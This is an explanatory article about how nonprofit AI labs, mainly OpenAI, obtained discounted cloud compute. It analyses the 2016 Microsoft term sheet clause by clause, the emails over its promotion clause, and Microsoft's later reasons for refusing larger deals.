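# Conditional compute and sponsorship deals in AI labs founded as nonprofits

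## Why nonprofit AI labs need other people's computers

Several well-known artificial intelligence (AI) research organisations began as nonprofits, with no shareholders and a stated public purpose. They have rarely owned enough computers for the work they planned. Technology companies have supplied them with free or discounted machines, but have often wanted something in return, such as praise for a product, a promise to use no other supplier, or a say in the lab's decisions.

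These companies provide compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or money. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for video games but also suited to the arithmetic in neural networks. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab seeking a sponsor therefore has few companies to ask, and most of them develop AI themselves.

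How much compute a nonprofit needs depends on what it does. OpenAI, which started in 2015 and now makes ChatGPT, trains models. So does EleutherAI, which grew out of an online group of volunteers in 2020 and gives its language models away. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, trains open models. Epoch AI evaluates other organizations' models and writes benchmarks (standard tests) to do so. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) also evaluates models, measuring how much AI systems can do without human help. Evaluators need far less compute, but they can do little without access to companies' models, which a company can give, charge for or withhold, as it can with compute.

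### Why a single experiment takes so many chips

OpenAI's founders did not initially think they needed huge clusters of machines. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a February 2016 email in which Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Elon Musk, the lab's co-chair, that clusters were well worth having but that powerful ideas from top people mattered more. Sutskever had changed his view by June 2017.

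In a June 2017 note, Sutskever distinguished between using compute to run many experiments in parallel and using it to run one big experiment quickly. He credited big, fast experiments with 95% of progress. For years a large cluster had helped only with running many experiments, because nobody could speed up a single experiment by spreading it over many machines. A university group could therefore test the same kind of idea as Google, just fewer of them. Then several research groups worked out how to combine hundreds of GPUs, and an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle took about as long as a small one. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger as a result.

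The model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) took about 253,000 chip-hours to train. The work took seven weeks on a cluster of up to 512 chips and would have taken 29 years on one. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar number of hours on an older chip, at a cost of €500,000 assuming €2 per chip-hour. Both runs are small beside those of the leading companies, which occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for several months, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

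Labs need many chips for memory as well as speed. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers split individual matrix calculations across several. These chips must swap partial results throughout the run, which takes very fast connections. On the cluster in Munich that trained the German and English model, each chip had its own 400-gigabit-per-second port to the chips in other machines. The lab therefore needs a block of linked machines that are all free at the same time for weeks, and idle GPUs scattered around a data centre are of little use. A supplier who provides such a block may have to turn away paying customers.

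By July 2017, Sutskever had argued that breakthroughs consistently came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers struggle to keep a slower experiment in mind and improve on it. If training can take only a week or so, the number of chips limits how large an idea a lab can try. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, while he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in capital cost and another $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially from year to year. He saw reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

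That estimate now looks far too low. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the newer one includes the cost of serving around a billion users, and because OpenAI rents nearly all its machines, while Sutskever was thinking of buying them. But research and training took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If that split has held, one year of research and training now costs more than twice what he expected the hardware for the whole project to cost.

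### A billion dollars announced, $137 million received

*Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), published on 11 December 2015, presented OpenAI as a nonprofit research company whose work was "free from financial obligations" and which could therefore concentrate on doing good. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, co-chaired the company. The donors included both men, chief technology officer Greg Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Y Combinator's research arm, the Indian software company Infosys, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers over the internet. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

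OpenAI had a compute supplier among its backers from the first day. It ran its early research on AWS, and an internal Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, which the technology news site GeekWire found among court papers, described the arrangement as $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. If the deck is right, the nonprofit had already made a sizeable commitment to a cloud company.

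The $1 billion figure was partly for show. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide. According to OpenAI (2024), *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. A later post, OpenAI (2024), *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, puts total cash donations at $137 million and also lists compute credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. On those figures, cloud companies supplied over 40% of everything the nonprofit received.

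Amazon's $1.8 million is hard to reconcile with the $50 million in Microsoft's slide deck. OpenAI may have moved to Azure after using only a small part of what AWS had offered, but neither document confirms this.

Donations fell so far behind partly because some of the announced donors had apparently not paid. In November 2017, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far and that people named on the website had given nothing, according to Brockman's notes of the conversation, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk's final share was under a third, so others must have given a good deal later. In the same conversation, he predicted that donors would "run to the hills" on hearing the figure of $10 billion. Musk himself had held back money that autumn while he and the other founders argued over who would control a possible for-profit company, and Hoffman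 covered salaries in the meantime.

A second cause was that rich people were more willing to invest than to donate. In January 2018 Brockman reported to Musk on his fundraising conversations. He wrote that people who took AGI seriously had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence, includes this letter and a message sent the same day by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla. Karpathy put the 2016 operating expenses of DeepMind, Google's London lab, at about $250 million without compute. That is well over what OpenAI's nonprofit ever raised in cash. He concluded that OpenAI's funding model could not reach the scale needed to compete.

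In notes from November 2017, however, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for the following year at no more than $150 million and added that more money would not make the lab move any faster at that point. The founders expected a shortage later, and their case for moving away from a purely nonprofit structure rested on that forecast about compute. OpenAI's account deserves some suspicion because it now has to defend its turn to profit, but Musk, now its opponent, agreed at the time that it would need far more money. In December 2018 he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed billions every year. The following year OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which took $1 billion from Microsoft.

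University researchers face the same gap with fewer options. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Companies produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models.

### What a sponsor can give, and what it can ask for

Support that comes as goods or services instead of money is in-kind support. It need not be compute. An early sponsor page of OpenAI, from when the lab had 60 full-time staff, thanks a long row of companies for free access to their products, among them GitHub, Cloudflare and Nvidia. Compute itself reaches a lab in several forms:

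- A gift: the supplier lets the lab use its machines and charges nothing.
- A discount: the lab pays, but less than other customers do.
- Credits: the supplier gives the lab a balance that it can spend only on that supplier's services.
- Hardware: the supplier hands over the machines, and the lab finds the space, power and staff to run them.
- An equity investment paid partly in compute: the supplier buys a stake in the lab and delivers some of the price as time on its own cloud.

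The stated value of such support is usually based on the list price, the published price of a cloud service. In September 2016, for example, Microsoft offered OpenAI compute with a list price of $60 million for $10 million. Providing the service normally costs the supplier much less than the list price, so a $50 million discount costs it less than $50 million. The discount is also worth less than that to the lab, unless the lab would otherwise have bought the same amount at full price. OpenAI did not explain which prices it used for its totals for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the 40% share above may well be too high.

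Credits can also go unused. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer AI access to academic and nonprofit researchers, six of which hand out credits. Nearly all explained who could apply, but six of the ten did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it. Lavinda had also won a 25-seat workspace from an AI company and asked the university for permission to use it, as its policy required. Eighteen days later, the university had sent only an automatic ticket. This is one case at one university, but it shows that a recipient may not be able to use an award when it is announced.

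The conditions that come with support vary more than the forms do. Six kinds account for most of what companies have asked of AI labs:

| Condition | What the recipient accepts |
|---|---|
| Promotion clause | It must praise, recommend or publicise the sponsor's products. |
| Product feedback | It must try the sponsor's products and report how to improve them. |
| Exclusivity | It may use only one supplier, or must give one company sole rights to what it makes. |
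| Licence | The sponsor may use the recipient's technology, often in products for sale. |
| Approval right | The sponsor can block certain decisions, even without a board seat or a vote. |
| Secrecy | The recipient may not disclose the terms, or certain things it learns through the deal. |

OpenAI has faced all six conditions from one company, Microsoft. In a 2016 draft with promotion, feedback and secrecy terms, Microsoft asked mostly for OpenAI's time and reputation. Its 2019 investment brought exclusivity, a licence and approval rights, which gave Microsoft rights over the technology and over the organisation itself.

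### Where the evidence comes from

Companies seldom publish the terms on which they provide compute, and emails arguing about those terms almost never become public. OpenAI is the exception because Musk sued it, along with Altman and Microsoft, for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The suit made private emails, slide decks, text messages and sworn testimony public. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents in January 2026 and cautioned that they are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support its claims. Parts remain redacted, including the sums in some of Microsoft's internal cost discussions.

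OpenAI has responded with its own selections. One of Musk's filings quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI published longer notes of the September 2017 call the quotation came from, which show that Musk used those words while asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation. The longer notes clearly change the meaning, but OpenAI, as the defendant, had every reason to choose excerpts that helped its case. The trial did not settle whose account is right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and never reached the underlying allegations (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

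The documents are most useful for narrow questions, such as what Microsoft offered on a given day and how Musk or Altman replied within the hour. They are less useful for establishing motives, and a draft shows what a company asked for, which may differ from what the parties signed. There is no comparable collection for EleutherAI, Ai2, Epoch AI and METR, and most of what outsiders know about their arrangements comes from what the organisations or their sponsors chose to publish. Their deals may look tidier than OpenAI's partly because outsiders haven't seen their internal emails.

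## The 2016 Microsoft offer to OpenAI, clause by clause

OpenAI's contract with Amazon was due for renewal in September 2016. Altman wanted to leave, even though the contract gave the lab $50 million of computing for $10 million. In late August he told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and asked whether Musk minded the switch. Musk said he hated Microsoft's marketing department but slightly preferred the company to Amazon, because he thought better of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, than of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

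Musk also asked what had happened with Amazon. According to messages GeekWire found in the court filings, Altman answered that Amazon had become difficult about its terms and conditions, "especially on marketing commits", and that its service wasn't very good technically. He did not say what Amazon wanted OpenAI to promote. Marketing duties were clearly part of why he was leaving Amazon, but the draft Microsoft sent him within weeks also included them.

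### What Microsoft offered and what it asked for

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the draft in full. The draft is a term sheet, a summary of proposed terms that two parties discuss before a contract is written. Only its confidentiality terms were binding, and they rested on a non-disclosure agreement of 17 March 2016, so the two companies had been talking for at least six months. Microsoft would write the contract and hoped to sign it on 19 September, three days after Altman forwarded the terms to Musk.

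**Price.** Microsoft would supply compute with a list price of $60 million over three years, and OpenAI would pay $10 million. The subsidy was $50 million, or 83% of the list price. OpenAI would owe the $10 million even if it used none of the compute, because it had to make up any shortfall at the end of the term. Its real discount therefore depended on how much it used. If it used half the allowance, it would pay $10 million for $30 million of compute, a discount of 67%. If it used less than a sixth, it would pay more than the list price.

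The subsidy cost Microsoft much less than $50 million. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes a 2017 email in which Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company had projected a $15 million loss on the deal over three years. With $10 million coming in from OpenAI, that implies Microsoft expected the service to cost it about $25 million. OpenAI also gained less than it appears to have, at least compared with its existing Amazon deal. If Amazon had renewed on the old terms, OpenAI would have paid the same $10 million for $50 million of compute, so Microsoft was offering an extra $10 million at list price. However, Amazon might not have renewed without the marketing commitments.

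**Capacity.** Microsoft did not specify in the draft how many GPUs OpenAI would get. It offered a share of a preview cluster in the south-central United States for short-term needs, then access to new clusters of Nvidia K80 GPUs that would go live in the last quarter of 2016. It stated an "intention" to add more in early 2017. Microsoft alone would decide where the machines were located, and the two sides would take at least 30 days to work out how quickly OpenAI could scale up.

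Microsoft promised 99.95% uptime, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime a month. This was Azure's standard guarantee, and it covered the connection to at least one machine in a group of two or more. That suits a website, which can keep running on one machine when another fails. But a training run spread over hundreds of linked GPUs may have to stop when it loses a few of them, so the guarantee was probably of little use for OpenAI's biggest experiments.

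**Product feedback and promotion.** Under one clause, OpenAI would evaluate and suggest improvements to three Microsoft products: CNTK, a toolkit for building neural networks; Azure Batch, which runs large jobs across many machines; and HDInsight, which processes large data sets. It would also work with Microsoft to "evangelize" them to its "research and developer ecosystems", and evangelize Azure as its preferred public cloud. Technology companies commonly use "evangelize" to mean promoting products to developers, so whoever drafted the clause may have thought it routine.

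The clause gave OpenAI a choice only about adopting the products, which it would do "at their sole discretion" when that made sense for its research. The duty to evangelize had no such qualification. Read literally, the clause would have required OpenAI to recommend CNTK to other researchers even if it had rejected CNTK for its own work.

**Publicity.** The two companies would issue a joint press release, with blog posts and videos. Altman and Nadella would announce the partnership on stage at Ignite, a Microsoft conference. Microsoft listed reaching a new audience of developers among its goals for the deal. Nadella testified at the 2026 trial that the company had offered the discount hoping for a marketing benefit, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026).

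**Secrecy.** Neither side could reveal that the term sheet existed, what was in it or what they had discussed. If the final contract had kept both this term and the promotion clause, researchers would have heard OpenAI praise Azure without knowing it had agreed to do so. This seems worse than the stage appearance or the press release, which anyone would recognise as publicity. Researchers trust informal recommendations from each other because they assume nobody has paid for them.

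### Five days of emails

Altman forwarded the terms on the afternoon of 16 September with a two-line summary. He wrote that OpenAI would get $60 million of compute for $10 million, "and input from us on what they deploy in the cloud." He presented product feedback as a benefit to OpenAI and did not mention promotion. The feedback was partly a benefit, since a lab that advises its supplier on hardware may get hardware that suits it.

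Musk replied 33 minutes later that the terms made him feel nauseous, and pasted in the clause about evaluating and evangelizing the products. Altman answered within half an hour that he'd had the same reaction and that Microsoft had "already agreed to drop" the clause. Either he had sent Musk a version that he knew was out of date, or Microsoft had agreed to the change within the hour. Either way, Microsoft gave up the clause with little resistance, perhaps because it expected publicity anyway.

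The two men then disagreed about whether to have a contract at all. Musk proposed that Microsoft donate spare computing time and let people know about it, with no agreement and either side free to end the arrangement at any time. Altman replied that the lab had originally wanted exactly that, but "the team wanted more certainty that capacity will be available". He promised to make sure no strings were attached. Musk again asked to keep it low-key, with no certainty on either side and no contract. Altman said he would see "how much $" he could get in that direction, so he evidently expected the amount to depend on the form of the deal.

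The researchers wanted a contract for a practical reason. Spare computing time comes from machines that paying customers aren't using, and the supplier takes them back when demand rises. That is good enough for many small experiments, but it makes a big run hard to plan, even though engineers can save the run and resume it after an interruption. A supplier that guarantees a block of linked machines will usually want something in return, such as money, a minimum term or a favour.

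Musk's version avoided the duty to promote Microsoft but gave up the guaranteed supply of compute. It also let Microsoft withdraw at any moment, and neither man mentioned in these emails that staff who depend on a sponsor's machines may well be polite about it in public even without a promotion clause. A firm three-year supply agreement with no marketing duties would have protected OpenAI better on both counts, and Altman seems to have been working towards one when Musk asked for no contract.

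The result fell between the two positions. On 20 September Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, reported that Microsoft would "do the agreement for a full $50m". OpenAI would make a "good faith effort at OpenAI's sole discretion", either side could terminate at any time, and there would be no evangelizing. Teller didn't say what the good-faith effort was for, but it probably replaced the duties to evaluate and promote the products. OpenAI's discretion had covered only whether to adopt the products in the September draft, but now seems to have covered everything it was to do for Microsoft.

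The deal would involve a contract, which Musk had not wanted. It would not guarantee the three years of capacity the team had wanted, because Microsoft could terminate at any time. Teller also did not say whether OpenAI would still owe the full $10 million minimum payment if it left early. If it did, its right to terminate would be worth much less.

Musk agreed just after midnight, provided that Microsoft did not use the deal "in active messaging". He wrote that not seeming like "Microsoft's marketing bitch" would be worth "way more than $50M".

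### Did OpenAI pay to get rid of the clause?

Teller's phrase "a full $50m" is ambiguous, and the price of OpenAI's independence depends heavily on what it means. When the emails came out in late 2024, GeekWire took it to mean that OpenAI would pay $50 million. If so, the lab's bill for the same compute rose from $10 million to $50 million and its discount shrank from 83% to 17%, so dropping the clause cost it $40 million. Musk's remark would fit this reading, as a comment that the higher price was worth paying.

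The phrase can also refer to the subsidy. Getting $60 million of compute for $10 million is a discount of $50 million, the same amount as the "donation" in Altman's August email. On this reading, Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement without raising the price.

Later evidence strongly favours the second reading. Tanzer's 2017 email describes the 2016 deal as one in which OpenAI "agreed to pay $10M for $60M in Azure services". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* gives the same figures, but it draws on the same email thread, so it isn't independent support. The hourly rates that PC Gamer took from the exhibit also support this reading. OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU-hour against a list price of $1.15. If it had paid $50 million for $60 million of compute, the rate would have been about $0.96. The actual discount was 79%, slightly below the 83% implied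 by paying $10 million for $60 million of services, possibly because the allowance also covered services other than GPUs.

OpenAI could hardly have afforded the higher price. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show total expenses of $11.2 million in 2016 and $28.7 million in 2017. Paying $50 million over three years would have taken nearly $17 million a year, more than the lab's total spending in 2016 and well over half of its spending in 2017. OpenAI later counted at least $50 million in credits and discounts from Azure, which would be hard to explain if Microsoft had cut the 2016 discount to $10 million.

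Tanzer's email also rules out a third possibility, that Microsoft gave OpenAI $50 million of compute for nothing, as the word "donation" would normally suggest. According to the email, OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million.

If the discount survived, Musk meant that he would rather have lost the whole subsidy than accept the clause, and was not defending a price OpenAI had agreed to pay. By then he no longer had to choose, which made it easier to value reputation above the money. Still, $50 million was more than OpenAI spent in 2016 and 2017 combined, and Musk might have borne some of the loss because he had promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

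What OpenAI did give up was certainty. Nobody in the emails put a price on that.

### Whose good opinion was at stake

The *OpenAI Email Archives* give a fairly clear idea of who would have thought less of OpenAI for promoting Azure. The September emails don't identify these people, but the founders had discussed their image at length in messages the previous winter.

In November 2015, while drafting the launch announcement, Brockman told Musk that it mainly had to appeal to the research community, or at least to the people OpenAI wanted to hire. He hoped the lab would enter the field "as a neutral group" that collaborated widely, and would shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Microsoft wanted OpenAI to evangelize to its "research and developer ecosystems", which included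 the same people.

Musk also saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", and suggested a simple OpenAI announcement for general readers with a link to a longer version for recruits. He asked for changes to make the text look neutral rather than centred on Altman's Y Combinator. Two days earlier he had objected to a plan that made the lab sound like a Y Combinator subsidiary. He therefore disliked the lab looking like someone else's project before the Microsoft offer, even when the other organisation was an incubator run by his co-founder.

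On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and reported that the team was in good spirits because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk wrote to the staff that day that larger organisations had them outmanned and outgunned, "but we have right on our side and that counts for a lot."

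A list of salaries Brockman sent Musk in February 2016 shows how much the lab was relying on this. OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus. One engineer it was trying to hire earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Facebook's research group had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid him just over $508,000 in 2017, according to the tax filings on ProPublica.

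These figures allow a rough check on Musk's claim that avoiding the clause was worth more than $50 million. If OpenAI's reputation saved it $500,000 a year per researcher, the gap between its standard offer and the Facebook engineer's pay, then $50 million over three years would equal the saving on about 33 researchers. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017. To do that much damage, the clause would have had to wipe out the saving on more than half the staff, and nobody suggested it would.

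The true saving was probably smaller, too, because a good reputation did not always keep pay down. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman called the best person at Google Brain, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock there. OpenAI paid him $808,000 in 2016. When Musk saw the salary list, he had said to go higher and do whatever it took to get the best people. Some researchers accepted lower pay because of the mission, while others joined at close to the market rate. Musk's estimate looks too high, though a lab trying to establish itself had good reason to be careful.

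There was some reason to think outsiders would judge OpenAI by its cloud supplier. OpenAI listed Amazon's cloud business among its donors at launch. Hours later, according to GeekWire, Nadella asked his team how the lab could remain truly open if it was tied only to Amazon. As a competitor, he was hardly neutral, but researchers at other companies could easily have had the same thought about Microsoft a year later.

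Microsoft was also an awkward brand for OpenAI to promote in 2016. Mark Zuckerberg had criticized Musk's fears about AI, and when a journalist asked for a response that April, Musk cited Microsoft's recent chatbot as an example of how quickly the technology could turn "incredibly negative". He wrote that the wise course was to make sure no one company or person controlled AI, and that he and the others had created OpenAI for that reason. Five months later, he read a draft under which OpenAI would recommend Microsoft's AI tools to other researchers.

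### What the companies announced in November

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership on 15 November 2016. With the promotion duty gone, one might have expected something close to the low-key arrangement that Musk had asked for. Much of the publicity in the September draft appeared all the same:

| Term in the September draft | What happened in November |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gives feedback on Microsoft's products | OpenAI publicly promised feedback to the Azure team |
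| OpenAI evangelizes CNTK, Azure Batch and HDInsight | OpenAI named none of them; Microsoft named the first two as strengths of Azure |
| OpenAI evangelizes Azure as its preferred public cloud | OpenAI called Azure its primary cloud platform and praised its hardware |
| Joint press release, with blog posts and videos | Both companies published blog posts, and Altman appeared in a video with a Microsoft executive |
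| Altman and Nadella announce the deal at Ignite | The companies announced it online in November |

OpenAI's own post was fairly restrained. In *OpenAI and Microsoft*, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) wrote that Azure had impressed them by offering K80 GPUs set up for deep learning, with fast connections between them, and that they were excited about the newer chips to come. They called Microsoft another organisation that believed in democratizing access to AI. Most of this is specific enough to be a real technical opinion, and large experiments did need fast connections.

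According to the post, OpenAI also expected to use "thousands to tens of thousands of these machines" in the coming months. If OpenAI had spent the whole allowance on GPUs at $1.15 an hour, it could have run about 2,000 of them continuously for three years, or 10,000 for about seven months. The post therefore described a scale that OpenAI could reach only for short periods or with a much larger deal, and it implied a bigger role for Azure in the lab's future than the existing contract covered.

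Microsoft went further in its announcement, writing that OpenAI "chose Microsoft Azure as their primary cloud platform". It attributed OpenAI's choice to Microsoft's research in deep learning, its support for open-source technology, and products including Azure Batch and the Cognitive Toolkit, the new name for CNTK. Two of the three products from the abandoned clause thus appeared in the announcement, in Microsoft's words. OpenAI was paying about a sixth of the list price, which was surely among the reasons for its choice. Neither company mentioned this in its post, so readers would have taken the choice for a purely technical judgement.

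Microsoft's second post, *Choose Azure, like OpenAI did, to power your compute intensive workloads*, directly addressed customers. Its title is hard to describe as anything but active messaging, the one thing Musk had asked Microsoft not to do. He had set this condition in an email to his own chief of staff, and it may never have reached the contract. Both posts also introduced OpenAI as a nonprofit that Elon Musk had co-founded, with his name first. The next day, Channel Futures ran Bloomberg's story as *Microsoft, Elon Musk's 'OpenAI' Strike Cloud Partnership* (2016), putting Musk's name beside Microsoft's in the headline.

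Dropping the clause ended OpenAI's duty to promote Azure but did not stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's name to promote itself. Preventing that requires a separate term that restricts the sponsor's use of the recipient's name and logo, or at least lets the recipient approve announcements in advance. Teller's summary of the revised deal mentions no such term. US tax law also treats thanking a sponsor differently from advertising its products.

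The change still made some difference. OpenAI did not recommend CNTK, Azure Batch or HDInsight in its announcement, and after November it could say as little about Azure as it liked. In January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he did not feel the company had "earned much branding or marketing benefit" from working with OpenAI so far.

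## What companies gain from giving compute, and when they refuse

Before Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on terms, Microsoft's staff wrote down what they hoped to gain in an August 2016 slide deck titled "OpenAI on Azure Big Compute", which GeekWire found. Azure was trying to catch up with Amazon's cloud in market share, and OpenAI was a well-known Amazon customer it could win over. Staff also hoped for a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU services, "thought leadership" in AI, and a "net-new audience" of developers and startups.

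OpenAI would pay less than it cost Microsoft to provide the service, so the money would come mainly from other customers, who might see a respected lab using Azure and rent machines at the normal price. The staff also noted in the deck that OpenAI was a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A lab without products to sell could aim for striking research, and Microsoft would share the credit. Microsoft therefore valued OpenAI's nonprofit status at least partly for the publicity it could bring.

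Microsoft sought the halo effect quite directly, using its partnership with OpenAI to promote its new GPU machines, the Azure N-series. The machines went on general sale on 1 December 2016, about two weeks after Microsoft and OpenAI announced the partnership. In a roundup of product news for data scientists, Microsoft promoted them with OpenAI's remark that Azure "has impressed us". Microsoft's online video *Why OpenAI chose Azure* covered both the lab's choice and the launch of the machines.

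### Why spare machines are cheap to give

Cloud customers expect to start work within minutes, so a cloud company buys machines before it has customers for all of them, and some stand idle at any given time. The company has already paid for the chips, the building and the network, so lending an idle machine to a lab mainly adds to the electricity bill. The list price has to cover all of those costs and the hours when nobody rents the machine, and still leave a profit.

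The 2016 deal gives a rough idea of the difference. Microsoft's implied cost of about $25 million was 42% of the list price. If that ratio also held for GPUs, each GPU-hour cost Microsoft about 48 cents, twice what OpenAI paid. On that assumption, OpenAI got a discount of 91 cents per GPU-hour, while Microsoft lost about 24 cents. Microsoft's expected loss was $15 million over three years, or $5 million a year, which a company of its size could easily treat as marketing.

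However, $25 million is far more than the electricity would have cost. Microsoft must have included some of the hardware cost too, so it probably did not expect OpenAI to use only spare computing capacity.

The estimate also depended on how fast OpenAI used its allowance. According to PC Gamer, Tanzer wrote in 2017 that the lab would use up its three-year allowance in half the time. At that rate, if OpenAI spent it all on GPUs, it would use about 4,000 at a time instead of 2,000, and a supplier is much less likely to have that many to spare.

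Once the spare machines run out, the supplier has to either turn away paying customers and lose their revenue or buy more hardware. If it buys machines for one lab, it pays their full price and has to find another use for them when the lab leaves. AI labs tend to run into this problem sooner than other recipients because they want large blocks of the newest chips, which are the least likely to be idle.

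### The $300 million request

In June 2017 Musk spoke to Nadella about a much bigger project. OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs to train an AI system to beat the best human players of Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. Musk told colleagues afterwards that this would "obviously be a major opportunity for Microsoft to promote Azure". Nine months earlier, he had asked Microsoft not to actively publicize its deal with OpenAI. Publicity was now the main thing he was offering, though he may have seen a difference between Microsoft advertising a success and OpenAI recommending a product.

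An OpenAI system beat a professional player in August 2017, and Nadella sent Altman his congratulations. Altman replied later that month, asking for a "big partnership" on the full game between teams of five. Sherwood News quotes his estimate that the compute would cost "probably something like $300MM [million] at Azure list prices". He wrote that OpenAI could fund some of that, "but not that much". The estimate was more than ten times what OpenAI spent in all of 2017.

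Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to do the deal if it broke even on gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service), or if he could reasonably call the loss "a marketing expense", but he wrote that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". He expected Altman's and Musk's names to give Azure some "pop". He also thought that such a large order would push his team and its suppliers to work at a greater scale.

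A few days later he had an estimate that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the current contract, and he called that a "non-starter". Tanzer would tell Altman that the numbers were "huge even for Microsoft".

Altman had asked for five times as much compute as in 2016, measured at list price, but the expected loss was ten times as large. OpenAI's small contribution cannot fully explain the difference. If compute had still cost Microsoft 42% of the list price, $300 million worth would have cost it $125 million, so it would have lost no more than that even if OpenAI had paid nothing. Zander's figure of $150 million implies a cost of at least half the list price. New machines are the most likely reason for the higher cost, though he may have counted costs that the earlier estimate left out.

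Publicity would have had to be extremely effective to make up for such a loss. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes Zander telling Nadella that the deal would need to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue "that couldn't be gained in a more efficient way". If Microsoft kept 30 cents of each extra dollar after direct costs, $500 million would just cover a $150 million loss. The efficiency condition was probably harder to meet, because the sponsorship had to bring in more than Microsoft could gain by spending $150 million on ordinary advertising or on discounts for thousands of smaller customers.

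The Dota work was also the wrong kind of publicity for Microsoft. Zander reported that the company's public relations and marketing staff did not want to promote "machines beating humans", and that they believed Nadella felt the same way. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suggested steering some of the work towards AI that extends human intellect. He had already raised the idea with Brockman in a friendly call but hadn't sensed much interest. OpenAI kept its research question, and Microsoft had one less reason to fund the work. If OpenAI had had no alternative to Microsoft, the company could easily have made Horvitz's suggestion a condition of its support.

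### From publicity to commercial rights

Altman then proposed instead that OpenAI work with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, and make "an open offer to share their technology and IP" (intellectual property) in return for more support for Dota. In the emails published so far, OpenAI was the first to offer access to its technology in exchange for compute, well before Microsoft bought a licence in 2019. The Xbox team liked the idea but was not willing to cover the extra $35–50 million in Azure credits.

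Cost alone can't explain this second refusal. The credits were worth no more than the $50 million discount of 2016. If Altman's figure was at list price, they would have cost Microsoft perhaps $15–21 million at the earlier ratio, close to the loss it had accepted the first time. But more of the same support would have brought Microsoft less publicity than the first deal, because it had already announced that it had won OpenAI from Amazon.

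By January 2018 Microsoft's executives were asking what else they were getting. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone inside Microsoft or among its other partners, but he could not tell what research the lab was doing or how it might help Microsoft "get ahead". He complained that there was "no real learning/feedback cycle" with the lab. Kevin Scott wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning chips it could rent from anyone. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, who had announced the partnership in 2016, agreed that the arrangement no longer made financial sense.

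OpenAI's published research gave Microsoft little advantage over Amazon or Google, because they could read it too. Horvitz had told Scott that the lab was sharing its work openly, in line with its basic principles. Zander argued that Microsoft should walk away entirely only if it was convinced that OpenAI would produce no "unique / valuable IP" for its cloud partner. To sell that kind of advantage, OpenAI would have had to keep some of its work from everyone else.

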